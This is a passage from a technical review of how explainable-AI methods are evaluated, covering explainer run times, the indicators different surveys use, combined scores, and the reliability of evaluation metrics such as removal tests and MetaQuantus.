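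A report should also state the sampling budget, which is the number of altered copies or groups of features the explainer evaluates. In Eisenberg and colleagues' experiment, one run of the model took about 27 milliseconds. LIME used 500 altered copies, which would take 13.5 seconds at that rate, close to the measured 14.6 seconds. Kernel SHAP combined 64 samples with 32 background cases, which required 2,048 model runs and would take about 55 seconds. Running the model therefore took nearly all the time, and LIME was faster mainly because its settings required about a quarter as many runs.

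The number of samples can change with the software version without the user noticing. *Rule of Thumb* notes that the copy of LIME in OpenXAI, a benchmark package, draws 1,000 samples per explanation instead of the standard 5,000. The report should also name the SHAP variant, since *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes LIME as requiring more computation than Tree SHAP, whereas Eisenberg and colleagues found that it required less than Kernel SHAP.

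A report should also give the number of features and the spread over repetitions. Run times differed very little across Eisenberg and colleagues' three repetitions, with standard deviations of 0.02 seconds for LIME and 0.15 seconds for Kernel SHAP.

### Growth with the number of features

A stopwatch measures one case on one machine. To predict what happens with more features, one has to count steps. Calculating exact Shapley values by brute force means running the model on all 2ⁿ groups of n features. At one millisecond per group, the times are:

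| Features | Groups | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.016 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17.5 minutes |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 12.4 days |
| 40 | about 1.10 trillion | 35 years |

With 100 background cases instead of one, the 20-feature calculation would take 29 hours. A computer twice as fast could handle only one more feature in the same time.

Sampling avoids this growth. With 20 features, evaluating Kernel SHAP's default sample of 2,088 groups takes about two seconds at the same speed. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) states that Kernel SHAP's running time grows with the square of the number of features, and LIME's with the number of samples times the number of features. It states that Anchors' running time grows with the number of candidate rules kept at each step of the search times the number of samples per candidate. These formulas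 leave out constant factors, so they cannot be used to tell which explainer is faster on a particular data set.

Tree models allow a shortcut that gives exact values. A decision tree sends each case down a series of branches to a leaf, which holds the output. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced an algorithm, now known as Tree SHAP, that goes through the tree once and keeps track of what proportion of all the groups would reach each leaf. The number of steps grows with

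T · L · D²

where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves in a tree and D is the depth. With 100 trees of 64 leaves and depth 6, this is 230,400. Checking every leaf for every group of 20 features would take 6.7 billion steps.

Later versions are faster still. *Fast TreeSHAP* (2021) computes part of the answer in advance and stores it. In the example, this preparation takes about 2.5 million steps, but each patient then needs only 38,400, so the method saves steps overall from the thirteenth patient on. The number of preparation steps grows exponentially with tree depth, so the method is unsuitable for very deep trees. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) needs no such preparation, and its steps per patient grow at the same rate.

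*Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) notes that with the shortcut, the method is no longer model-agnostic, so a hospital that switches to a neural network has to go back to sampling or use an explainer designed for networks.

In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) estimated that computing precise attributions by sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time in their chronic kidney disease study, which had 333 features. Precise values that also cover interactions between pairs of features would have taken more than three years. They add that model-agnostic explainers are often practical for individual explanations but can quickly become impractical for entire data sets.

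### The price of consistency

Halving the spread between runs takes four times as many model calls, because the spread is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent samples. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026) prove a similar result for their explainer in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*. The number of samples needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of features and quadruples when the permitted error halves.

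In the variant of the risk score with a bonus of 0.20, each random order takes two model calls, one without glucose and one with it. Halving the standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.025 raises the number of calls from 8 to 32, and reaching 0.005 takes 800. But this model has only 16 groups of inputs, so 16 calls would give the exact values for all four inputs. Sampling is worthwhile only when there are too many inputs for an exact calculation.

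Sampling groups in pairs can be more accurate than sampling them independently. *ShapleyOG* (2026) describes paired sampling, which evaluates every sampled group together with its complement, the group of all features left out. In the bonus example, suppose glucose joins a group of other inputs, and then joins the group of those that were left out. Only one of the two groups contains BMI, so glucose contributes 0.70 once and 0.50 once, and the average is exactly 0.60. More complicated interactions leave some error, but often less than the same number of independent samples would.

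Measuring consistency also takes time, because the researcher has to run the explainer repeatedly. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of explainers for graph neural networks, compares up to 100 pairs of explanations for each case. If each explanation is used in only one pair, 100 pairs require 200 explanations, which would take 41 minutes with an explainer that needs 12.4 seconds for each. Comparing 15 explanations with one another gives 105 pairs in about three minutes, although these pairs overlap and so contain less information than 105 separate ones.

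### Equal budgets and whole curves

Using more samples makes an explainer slower and more consistent, so comparing explainers at arbitrary settings mostly measures the effect of the settings. The usual remedy is to give every explainer the same number of model calls. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) does this because it considers running the model the main bottleneck. This bottleneck can be severe, since in some uses each evaluation requires training a new model.

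Explainers that make the same number of model calls can take very different amounts of time. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) compared explainers of time-series forecasts at 50 model calls each. Kernel SHAP took 0.026 seconds, and TimeSHAP, an explainer designed for sequences, took 2.0 seconds. Preparing the altered copies of the input can also be slow. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), ordinary LIME took 4.4 seconds per photograph, and versions that filled the hidden patches with realistic content took longer.

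Chugh and colleagues' experiment on COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants, shows how much this can matter. Five of their explainers, including their own EAGLE, are variants of LIME that choose or use samples differently. The model was a random forest of 100 trees. The times were measured on a 24-core processor and averaged over five cases, each repeated five times. The last column gives the Jaccard index of the top five features between runs.

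| Explainer | 50 samples (s) | 500 samples (s) | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.028 | 0.113 | 0.77 |
| US-LIME | 0.234 | 1.65 | 0.53 |
| Tilia | 0.041 | 0.241 | 0.83 |
| EAGLE | 0.651 | 8.16 | 0.80 |
| BayesLIME | 1.05 | 14.6 | 0.77 |
| UnRAvEL | 68.4 | 102.3 | 0.50 |

UnRAvEL took about 900 times as long as LIME and was less consistent, so a longer calculation does not guarantee a more repeatable explanation. EAGLE was slightly more consistent than LIME on COMPAS and clearly more consistent on census income data (0.82 against 0.67). But it took 72 times as long on COMPAS, because it works out which samples would be most informative before running the model on them. In the 8.16 seconds EAGLE took, LIME could have used about 43,000 samples, enough to cut its sampling error to roughly a ninth, so LIME might well have been more consistent than EAGLE if given the same time.

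The result would change if each model call took a second. LIME and EAGLE would both need a little over 500 seconds for 500 samples, and EAGLE's careful choice of samples would add less than 2%. A fee for each call would have the same effect, and *ShaplEIG* (2026) notes that each run of a large model may cost money. It is therefore fair to compare methods using equal numbers of calls when the model is slow or expensive, but equal time is fairer when the model is fast.

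A comparison at a single budget, even a fair one, may not hold at other budgets. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) compared a sampling method, LeverageSHAP, with a version that uses the causal structure of the data to avoid redundant calculations. The new version had the lower average error at the smaller of two budgets (0.12 against 0.15), but the original had the lower error at twice that budget (0.058 against 0.068). Plotting error or spread against both calls and seconds would let readers choose a budget within their limits.

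### Timings from two related benchmarks

Perotti and colleagues recorded the time for every combination of data set, model and explainer in their tabular benchmark, which covers attributions, counterfactuals and rules. Readers can therefore see whether a slow result comes from the explainer or from the model it had to run.

Three of the same researchers took part in *Measuring What Matters*, which extends the approach to networks that process graphs, such as web accounts and the links between them. They explained 100 predictions for each task and data set, using two-layer networks on an A100 GPU with an Intel Xeon processor. These are average seconds per explanation for four of the eight explainers:

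| Explainer | Predicting a number for a node | Classifying a link | Predicting a number for a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.32 |
| GNNExplainer | 2.44 | 1.75 | 2.74 |
| GraphMask | 7.89 | 12.43 | 7.44 |

Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input by the model's slope, needs one model call, and the other three explainers need several. Nerini and colleagues report that Integrated Gradients takes about 100 times as long, although their own averages suggest roughly 40 times on these tasks. The extra time brought little benefit for feature attributions, where the two explainers' scores on a removal test differed by at most 0.01. GraphMask was the slowest and often did no better than a random ranking. The standard deviation of its time for classifying links was 18.19 seconds, more than the average, so the average is a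 poor predictor of the time for any one graph.

### When time should decide

Nerini and colleagues suggest limits of 100 to 300 milliseconds for interactive systems, seconds to minutes for batches, and hours for an audit if the quality justifies it. Suppose a hospital's model has 20 inputs and takes one millisecond per call. A limit of 300 milliseconds allows at most 300 calls, which is too few for Kernel SHAP at its default setting. If the hospital instead explains predictions for 10,000 patients over eight hours at night, it has 2.9 seconds for each, which is enough for Kernel SHAP at that setting if it uses a single background case.

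Execution time is more useful as a limit than as a score, because a doctor gains nothing when an explanation arrives in 10 milliseconds instead of 20. Averaging speed with fidelity would also reward the explainer that returns 0.25 for every input. A limit rules out the explainers that are too slow and leaves the choice among the rest to other criteria.

Execution time is a property of the method and its implementation, not of the explanation's content. The faster successors to the original Tree SHAP, for example, calculate the same values, so they improve the execution-time score without changing the explanations.

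## Which indicators the surveys agree on

Surveys of explanation quality agree that fidelity matters. They agree less about the other indicators, and some leave out execution time or bias detection. Much of the apparent disagreement is about names, because researchers use several terms for the same idea and sometimes give a single term more than one meaning.

The earliest of the five main proposals is a 2018 book chapter by Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Marko Bohanec. *Properties of Explanations*, a textbook section that restates their list, gives four properties of explainers, such as the range of models they work with, and nine properties of individual explanations. Zhou and colleagues (2021) use a shorter scheme, which Dembinsky and colleagues summarise as dividing explainability into interpretability (clarity, broadness and parsimony, meaning brevity) and fidelity (completeness and soundness).

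*A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) collects criteria from fifteen earlier surveys, including the one by Zhou and colleagues, and sorts them into eleven groups. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviews 361 papers published at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. It proposes twelve properties, called Co-12 because their names all begin with "Co".

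The largest and most recent proposal is the January 2026 review by Dembinsky and colleagues. They considered 1,459 papers, kept the 362 that proposed a new metric or a variant of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. The metrics assess seven desired properties: parsimony, plausibility, coverage (whether every case gets an explanation), fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency.

### One idea, several names

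The table shows where each proposal places the indicators. A dash means only that the proposal has no separate heading for that indicator. For example, Zhou and colleagues describe measures of stability but put them under broader headings.

| Indicator | Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec | Zhou and colleagues | Löfström and colleagues | Nauta and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
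| Similarity indicator | stability | – | – | continuity | continuity |
| Stability | stability | – | – | continuity | continuity |
| Consistency, including identity | stability (in part) | – | identity, stability | consistency | consistency |
| Separability | – | – | separability, consistency | contrastivity | plausibility |
| Fidelity | fidelity | fidelity | fidelity | correctness, completeness | fidelity |
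| Agreement between models | consistency | – | – | consistency | plausibility |
| Agreement between explainers | – | – | – | coherence | plausibility |
| Bias detection | – | – | fairness, bias detection | excluded | excluded |
| Execution time | algorithmic complexity | – | – | excluded | efficiency |

The first two rows are identical because none of the surveys separates similar real cases from slightly altered copies of one case. Both rows concern the idea that similar cases should get similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call this robustness, while Yeh and colleagues call it sensitivity and treat a high score as bad. Dembinsky and colleagues chose "continuity" to avoid confusion with the robustness of the model. Löfström and colleagues, for example, use "robustness" for how much a small change in the input alters the prediction, and a model can be robust in that sense while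 its explanations change completely.

"Stability" is also ambiguous. If LIME gives two different explanations for the same patient, Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec count this as low stability, because their definition covers random sampling as well as changes in the input. Dembinsky and colleagues would call it low consistency. Löfström and colleagues group identity with stability and define both as giving identical explanations for identical cases, so their list has no indicator for cases that are merely similar.

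"Consistency" is the most problematic term because it has at least three meanings in these five proposals. It can mean that repeated runs give the same explanation, that different models get the same explanation, or, in Löfström and colleagues' grouping with separability, that different cases get different explanations. An explainer can meet the first definition and fail the third, as the constant explainer does by returning 0.25 for every input on every run. An explainer that returns random numbers fails the first and meets the third. A paper that reports "high consistency" without defining it could therefore be describing either explainer.

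When different names for the same indicator are matched, fidelity is the only indicator with its own heading in all five lists. Consistency over repeated runs has a heading in four lists, stability and separability each have a heading in three, execution time in two, and bias detection in one.

The five surveys draw on one another, so their agreement is not independent. The fifteen papers Löfström's survey covers include the survey by Zhou and colleagues and a 2019 survey by Carvalho and colleagues, which had adopted Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec's list. Dembinsky and colleagues arrived at their seven properties partly by comparing earlier lists, three of which are in the table.

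The support for separability is especially weak. Löfström and colleagues found it only in the survey by Carvalho and colleagues and describe it as new there, although Honegger had proposed it in a master's thesis a year earlier. Nauta and colleagues cite Honegger for it, and Dembinsky and colleagues list Honegger and one other paper. Since these three surveys include separability largely because of one thesis, their agreement adds little to the case for it.

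### How often researchers propose each indicator

The number of sources varies greatly between indicators. In the table by Löfström and colleagues, nine surveys support fairness and bias detection and seven support fidelity, while identity and separability have one each. The other two large reviews count papers instead of surveys. The figures for Nauta and colleagues count the papers they list as applying each method, and those for Dembinsky and colleagues count the papers that proposed some version of it.

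| What the method measures | Papers applying it (Nauta and colleagues) | Papers proposing a version (Dembinsky and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, by removing features in order of importance | 31 | 75 |
| Fidelity, by comparing the outputs of a surrogate and the model | 24 | 34 |
| Stability under small changes | 19 | 19 |
| Consistency over repeated runs | none listed | 11 |
| Separability | none listed | 2 |
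| Agreement between explainers | 10 | 19 |
| Agreement between models | 2 | 4 |
| Execution time | excluded | 34 |
| Match with explanations written or marked by people | 62 | 69 |

The number of proposals for an indicator doesn't measure its merit. Dembinsky and colleagues left out papers that only reused an existing metric, so an indicator that everyone adopts unchanged gets a low count. Parameter randomisation, for example, has only five proposals. A high count can also reflect dissatisfaction with existing versions. A removal test requires choices about what replaces a feature, how many features to remove at a time, in what order, and how to score the change in output. Three options for each choice would give 81 versions of the test, and researchers who dislike one can easily propose another.

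Indicators that are easy to measure also get higher counts. Anyone who runs an explainer can time it, while testing separability requires comparing explanations for many pairs of cases. Dembinsky and colleagues similarly note that one strong metric may capture any of their seven properties better than several weak ones. They assign only one group of metrics to efficiency, though few people would claim that execution time is harder to measure than fidelity.

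The kind of research that gets published also influences which indicators the surveys agree on. Among the 312 papers in Nauta and colleagues' collection that introduced a new explainer, 41% worked with images and 22% with tables of data such as patient records. Heat maps and attributions dominate the reviews too. Dembinsky and colleagues found 25 groups of metrics that apply to attributions but only two that researchers had used for written explanations. An indicator for written explanations could therefore have few sources even if it is excellent.

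The counts also depend on how the reviewers define the groups. The largest of the 41 groups contains 119 papers that compare explanations with a known or expected answer. In 69 of them, people supplied the answer, and the other 50 used artificial data, where the researcher knows which features matter. The first kind mainly measures plausibility and the second can measure fidelity, so splitting the group would be reasonable, and guided removal, with 75 papers, would then be the largest. The meta-survey also has a problem with double counting. Its fifteen surveys cover between 739 and 2,750 different papers, depending on how much they overlap, and Löfström and colleagues do not know the exact number.

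The most common comparison is with explanations that people supply, and it is one of the easiest to misread. If a hospital's model wrongly relies on the hospital's name, a faithful explanation will show this and score badly against a doctor's list of relevant symptoms. There are only two proposals for measuring separability, but it detects an explainer that gives every input the same explanation.

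Researchers seldom check many properties together. Of the 312 papers that introduced an explainer, 33% offered only a few selected examples as evidence, and 58%, or 181 papers, evaluated it quantitatively. Of these, 73 measured a single property and 56 measured two. The single property was often coherence, Nauta and colleagues' name for plausibility. A new explainer may therefore reach its users without anyone having measured a property that the surveys agree matters.

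### Whether bias detection belongs on the list

Dembinsky and colleagues exclude fairness because it describes the model's behaviour rather than the explanation. Nauta and colleagues do the same, and regard using explanations to check a model for bias as an application of XAI, not an evaluation of it.

Löfström and colleagues include bias detection but are undecided about where it belongs. In their table, they define the group as the degree to which predictions are unbiased and list it as an aspect of the model. In their discussion, they instead treat bias detection as something users do. Once explanations help users recognise wrong predictions, users may also notice a pattern in those errors. The nine surveys behind the group may therefore support two different criteria, whether the model is fair and whether an explanation reveals that a model is unfair.

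Their conclusion also fits poorly with their own table. They conclude that more than half of the surveys consider four groups necessary: the model's performance, appropriate trust, explanation satisfaction and fidelity. But the table lists only seven of the fifteen surveys under fidelity, and nine under bias detection, which the conclusion omits. The survey by Zhou and colleagues emphasises fidelity but is missing from the fidelity row. Adding it brings the count to eight, just over half, which may explain why the conclusion includes fidelity but not why it omits bias detection.

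The argument for exclusion is convincing for attribution gaps, which describe the model, but less so for gaps in explanation quality. Even so, those gaps need no separate indicator because they are differences between groups in fidelity, stability or another score already on the list. Both reviews concentrate on metrics a computer can calculate alone, so they leave out experiments on whether people notice a bias.

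### Whether different models should get the same explanation

One property on Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec's list is how much explanations differ between models that were trained on the same task and make similar predictions. *Properties of Explanations* calls this property "somewhat tricky" because two such models may use different features, in which case high agreement is undesirable. Dembinsky and colleagues reject the assumption that different models should follow the same reasoning. They keep the comparison as one of their 41 groups, but place it mainly under plausibility.

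Nauta and colleagues' definition of consistency does include agreement between models, but only for models that give the same output for every possible input. This requirement, implementation invariance, applies to explainers that observe only inputs and outputs. Suppose one program multiplies glucose by 0.50, and another adds 0.25 × glucose twice. Their risk scores are always equal, so both programs should get the exact explanation A. An explainer that read the stored weights and reported 0.25 for the second program would be wrong.

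The hospital's old and retrained models give the same scores only to patients whose glucose and BMI are equal, so implementation invariance does not apply to them. Under Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec's definition of consistency, however, an explainer would score higher for giving both models the same explanation.

Separating the two requirements resolves much of the dispute. Nobody in these surveys defends different explanations for models that are equivalent in every respect, and the objection to the broader requirement is strong. Nauta and colleagues take an intermediate condition from earlier work, which is that models with the same design but different random starting points should get the same explanations when they follow the same reasoning. This is sensible but hard to test, because a researcher must already know how the models reason.

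### Which properties matter most

Dembinsky and colleagues set the most explicit priorities. They put fidelity first, because an explanation that need not be correct can be completely arbitrary. Consistency and continuity come next, followed by parsimony and plausibility, which make explanations easier to understand but do not show that the explanations are reliable. Coverage and efficiency come last, and they treat these as a bonus. They consider an exact order implausible because priorities depend on the setting.

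The argument for ranking fidelity first is good, but researchers measure fidelity in more conflicting ways than any other property. The ranking also cannot be absolute, because an explainer can still be rejected for being too slow, even though execution time ranks last.

Nauta and colleagues recommend using several methods that together cover as many of their twelve properties as possible, and reporting the results side by side. They do not rank the properties, which avoids arbitrary priorities, but a hospital that has to buy one system still needs some way to choose. *Properties of Explanations* calls fidelity one of the most important properties. It also describes comprehensibility, how well people understand an explanation, as extremely important and hard to define or measure.

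Löfström and colleagues focus instead on the user. They recommend comparing explainers by appropriate trust, which is how well people distinguish the model's correct predictions from its errors and act accordingly. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients. A doctor who always follows it acts correctly for 80. If explanations lead the doctor to reject 15 of the 20 wrong predictions, but also 10 of the 80 right ones, the doctor acts correctly for 85, so the explanations are useful.

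Appropriate trust measures behaviour rather than opinion, and it tests attributions and rules in the same way. However, it depends on the doctor and the model as well as the explanation, so a comparison is fair only if similar doctors use the same model with each explainer. As in experiments on bias detection, another group needs to see the model's predictions without any explanation. A poor result could also mean either that the explanation was unfaithful or that it was merely confusing. Fidelity scores help distinguish the two, so the proposals from Löfström's and Dembinsky's groups complement each other better than their rankings suggest.

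### Thresholds

None of these priorities comes with a minimum acceptable score. Löfström and colleagues looked for thresholds in all fifteen surveys and found none. Dembinsky and colleagues, with a much larger collection, report that few metrics have clear thresholds or benchmarks for a good explanation. A researcher can therefore show that one explainer scores higher than another without knowing whether either is acceptable.

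A universal threshold would be hard to set because most scores depend on the data and the settings. For example, suppose the rule were a Jaccard index of at least 0.80 for the top ten features. Even random explanations would pass with 11 features, but with hundreds of features a useful explainer might fail because the last few features in its top ten kept changing.

Dembinsky and colleagues suggest comparing scores with those of random or naive explanations on the same data. One can also put the result on a scale where a random explanation gets 0 and the best possible one gets 1:

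rescaled score = (random − observed) / (random − best)

This form suits measures where lower is better. In the removal test on the risk score, where the exact explanation A is the best possible, B's rescaled score is (0.375 − 0.2375) / (0.375 − 0.1875) = 0.73. For a real black box, nobody knows the best possible explanation, so usually only the random end of the scale is available. An explainer must still do better than chance to pass a fidelity test.

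### Attempts at one combined score

Dembinsky and colleagues found four proposals, from 2021 to 2024, for combining the indicators into a single number. The methods include rescaling each score, either by its theoretical limits or against random and perfect explanations, and then combining the results in a weighted sum or a harmonic mean. Researchers have not agreed on any of these proposals.

A made-up comparison between the constant explainer and a reasonably faithful one that uses random sampling shows how much depends on the method. All scores run from 0 to 1, and a random explanation gets 0 for fidelity.

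| Explainer | Fidelity | Stability | Consistency | Speed | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Sampling | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

With equal weights, the useless explainer has the best arithmetic mean. The sampling explainer overtakes it only when fidelity gets more than 27% of the total weight. The harmonic mean avoids this problem because a single score of 0 makes the result 0.

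But the harmonic mean works only if fidelity is on a suitable scale. In the earlier example, the constant explanation had a surrogate R² of 0.68, since even a crude linear formula follows the risk score fairly well. Using 0.68 instead of 0 for fidelity raises the constant explainer's harmonic mean to 0.89, and it again ranks first. The choice of scale can matter as much as the choice of formula, and readers can't check either from the final number alone.

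The choice of indicators affects how much weight each aspect of quality gets. Canha compared nine explainers on heart disease data, using ten properties from a literature review, and found that CIU covered those properties best. If a comparison like this counts every property equally, splitting one property into two doubles its influence. This is an obvious risk with stability and consistency, since both measure a kind of robustness, as Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge. Reporting the separate scores alongside any combined score at least lets a hospital apply its own priorities.

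Developers would also be tempted to optimise for a combined score, and the two large reviews differ on whether that is desirable. Nauta and colleagues see the greatest promise in building quality metrics into training, so that a model learns to be explainable as well as accurate. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it (Goodhart's law). They point to counterfactual explainers, many of which already search for the smallest change that alters the decision. Scoring such an explainer on how small its changes are mostly confirms that the search worked. Developers can still optimise for one indicator if they test the result with others not used in training.

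## Whether the scores themselves are reliable

An indicator of explanation quality is reliable if repeated measurements give similar results, and valid if it measures the intended property. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) notes that reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. For example, a bathroom scale that always shows five kilograms too much is reliable but wrong. Researchers can rarely test validity, because nobody knows the correct explanation of a real black box, but they can test reliability by measuring again with other cases, other indicators of the same property, or other settings.

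The idea of checking the scores' reliability systematically comes from psychological testing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) trained one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, and applied four explainers to all 10,000 test images. They added an edge detector, which outlines shapes in a picture without running the network. They then scored every heat map with two removal tests, one starting from the most important pixels and the other from the least important, and with the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the effect of changing that pixel alone.

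### Another sample of cases

Each image produces its own ranking of the explainers. To measure how well these rankings agree, Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means the same ranking for every image, and 0 means random rankings. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, for the removal test that starts from the most important pixels. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose rank was unusually steady, and to 0.13 when removed pixels were replaced with random colours instead of the average colour. For the single-pixel correlation, the value never exceeded 0.18.

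Tomsett and colleagues conclude that average scores are a poor guide to which explainer will be most faithful on a new image. This is right for a single image, but the average ranking may still be repeatable. With two explainers and many cases, alpha equals (2p − 1)², where p is the share of cases on which the better explainer wins. If it wins on 60% of cases, alpha is only 0.04. That explainer would still almost certainly win on a majority of cases in a new sample of 1,000, but only about 76% of the time in a sample of 20. For alpha to reach 0.65, it would have to win on about 90% of cases. A hospital choosing one explainer for all its patients can therefore use an average from a large sample, but a doctor looking at one explanation learns little from that average.

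The new sample also has to resemble the old one. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, frogs scored better than other classes on one removal test and worse on the other, so a sample with more frogs would give different averages. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. Its benchmark, LATEC, combines 17 explainers with 20 indicators of fidelity, stability and complexity (how concise an explanation is). It covers nine data sets of images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (objects represented as points in space), with three network designs for each kind of data.

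In LATEC, rankings that pool many cases mostly carried over between data sets and networks within the same kind of data, but not from one kind of data to another. LIME's median rank on the fidelity indicators, for example, was 16th of 17 on images but 6th of 14 on point clouds. LATEC contains no tables of patient records, so its rankings are weak evidence about a model like the risk score.

### Two indicators of the same property

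If two indicators both measure fidelity, images that score well on one should tend to score well on the other. Tomsett and colleagues found correlations of only 0.00 to 0.34 between the single-pixel correlation and the removal test that starts from the most important pixels. The removal test that starts from the least important pixels ranked the explainers in the opposite order. It placed the edge detector among the best, although the detector's heat maps contain no information about the network. The edge detector scored well because it gives low importance to large plain areas such as sky, and replacing these with the average colour removes little information.

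Low correlations do not prove that two indicators measure different things, because noise lowers correlations too. A standard formula from psychological testing is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not noise. Two indicators of exactly the same property, each with a reliability of 0.3, would correlate at only 0.3. A recent benchmark of explainers for models that read documents, *DocXEval* (2026), contains a likely example. Two of its fidelity indicators showed no correlation with any of the others, and the same two could not distinguish the explainers statistically. Noise is a simpler explanation for that than a separate kind of fidelity.

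For LATEC, Klein and colleagues tested whether an explainer's ranks on different indicators of one property varied less than random ranks would. On images, the indicators agreed in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP and two other SHAP methods. For four other explainers, they agreed in only about 27% of cases, compared with about 10% expected by chance. One of the four was occlusion, which covers part of an image and records how the output changes. Its fidelity ranks ranged from 2nd to 16th of 17. It ranked 16th on pixel flipping and 3rd on region perturbation, although the two removal tests are closely related, so a researcher who ran only one of them could reach very different conclusions about occlusion depending on which they chose.

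Agreement between indicators can also be misleading. The three complexity indicators in LATEC agreed almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues distrust them because they treat every pixel separately. Scattered dots can then count as simpler than one compact region, although people would probably find the region easier to understand. For three-dimensional scans, three of the eleven fidelity indicators produced the same ranking of all 17 explainers, and most of that ranking follows the order in which the results table lists them. The match may therefore reflect tied or missing scores rather than agreement.

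Some indicators agree because they are nearly the same calculation, such as maximum sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate in the comparison by Myana and colleagues. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) points out that researchers know very little about which indicators are redundant in this way.

### Other settings

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the top-ranked explanation method depended on the colour used to replace removed pixels. When the test removed the most important pixels first, the gradient multiplied by the input ranked first with the average colour, while SHAP ranked first with random colours. Both replacements are common, and nobody can say which is correct.

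Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, asked how far someone could exploit this freedom. They took a removal test and listed settings that published studies use: three options for how many pixels to remove at each step, three ways to replace them, and attributions with or without normalisation. They then chose the combination that most favoured one explainer over the other two. The table shows the results for 500 small chest X-rays, where lower scores are better. Saliency is an explainer that uses the size of the model's gradient.

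| Settings | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting settings | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 | LRP |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 | LRP |
| Chosen to favour Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 | Saliency |
| Chosen to favour Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 | Kernel SHAP |

Any of the three methods can rank first, depending on the setting. Saliency and Kernel SHAP differ by only about 2% in the last two rows, which could be noise, but LRP drops from first place to last, where it trails by more than 30%. Every setting has precedents in the literature, so a reader who saw only one row would have no reason to suspect that the ranking depends on the setting.

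As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues rank the explainers under every combination of settings and average the ranks. Over four data sets, LRP averaged 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and Saliency 0.41, where lower is better. The gap between the first two means little, because Kernel SHAP's ranks had a standard deviation of 0.31. The method also needs many times as much computation, and someone still has to choose the settings. The averages can also seem to conflict with individual results. On ImageNet photographs, Saliency had the best score under the starting settings and under all three manipulated ones, yet its average rank was the worst. Presumably the other combinations reversed the order, but readers need the score for each to check this.

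Stability scores similarly depend on the noise level. Suppose explainer X changes its attributions by 0.8 times the distance the input moves, while explainer Y changes them by 0.2 however far it moves. Within a radius of 0.1, maximum sensitivity is 0.08 for X and 0.20 for Y. Within a radius of 0.5, it is 0.40 for X and still 0.20 for Y, so the ranking reverses. The choice of similarity measure can also reverse a ranking, as it did for explanations B and C of the patient.

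### MetaQuantus: harmless and harmful disturbances

So far the tests have compared rankings. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, test an indicator more directly. Their software, MetaQuantus, rests on the idea that a good indicator should barely move when a disturbance is harmless and should move clearly when it is harmful. The procedure is as follows:

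1. Score the explanations of many cases from several explainers.
2. Disturb the inputs or the model's weights so slightly that the predictions stay the same. For the risk score, this might mean lowering glucose from 1 to 0.999.
3. Explain and score the cases again. The scores should look like the first set, and each explainer should keep its rank.
4. Disturb the inputs or weights so strongly that the predictions change, for example by multiplying every weight by a widely varying random number.
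5. Explain the original predictions again, although the model no longer makes them. The scores should differ from the first set, and they should be worse.
6. Repeat the disturbances several times, turn each of the four requirements into a number from 0 to 1, and average them.

MetaQuantus compares scores using the p-value of a statistical test, which is high when two sets of scores look similar. After harmful disturbances, it subtracts the p-value from 1, so a higher value is always better. For the other two requirements, it counts how often an explainer keeps its rank and how often a score gets worse.

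The table shows results for ImageNet photographs after disturbances to the model's weights. Hedström and colleagues designed the indicators in the last two rows to be useless, in order to test MetaQuantus itself.

| Indicator | Harmless: scores alike | Harmless: ranks kept | Harmful: scores differ | Harmful: scores worse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal test (pixel flipping) | 0.52 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
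| Parameter randomisation | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.45 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Always the same scores | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
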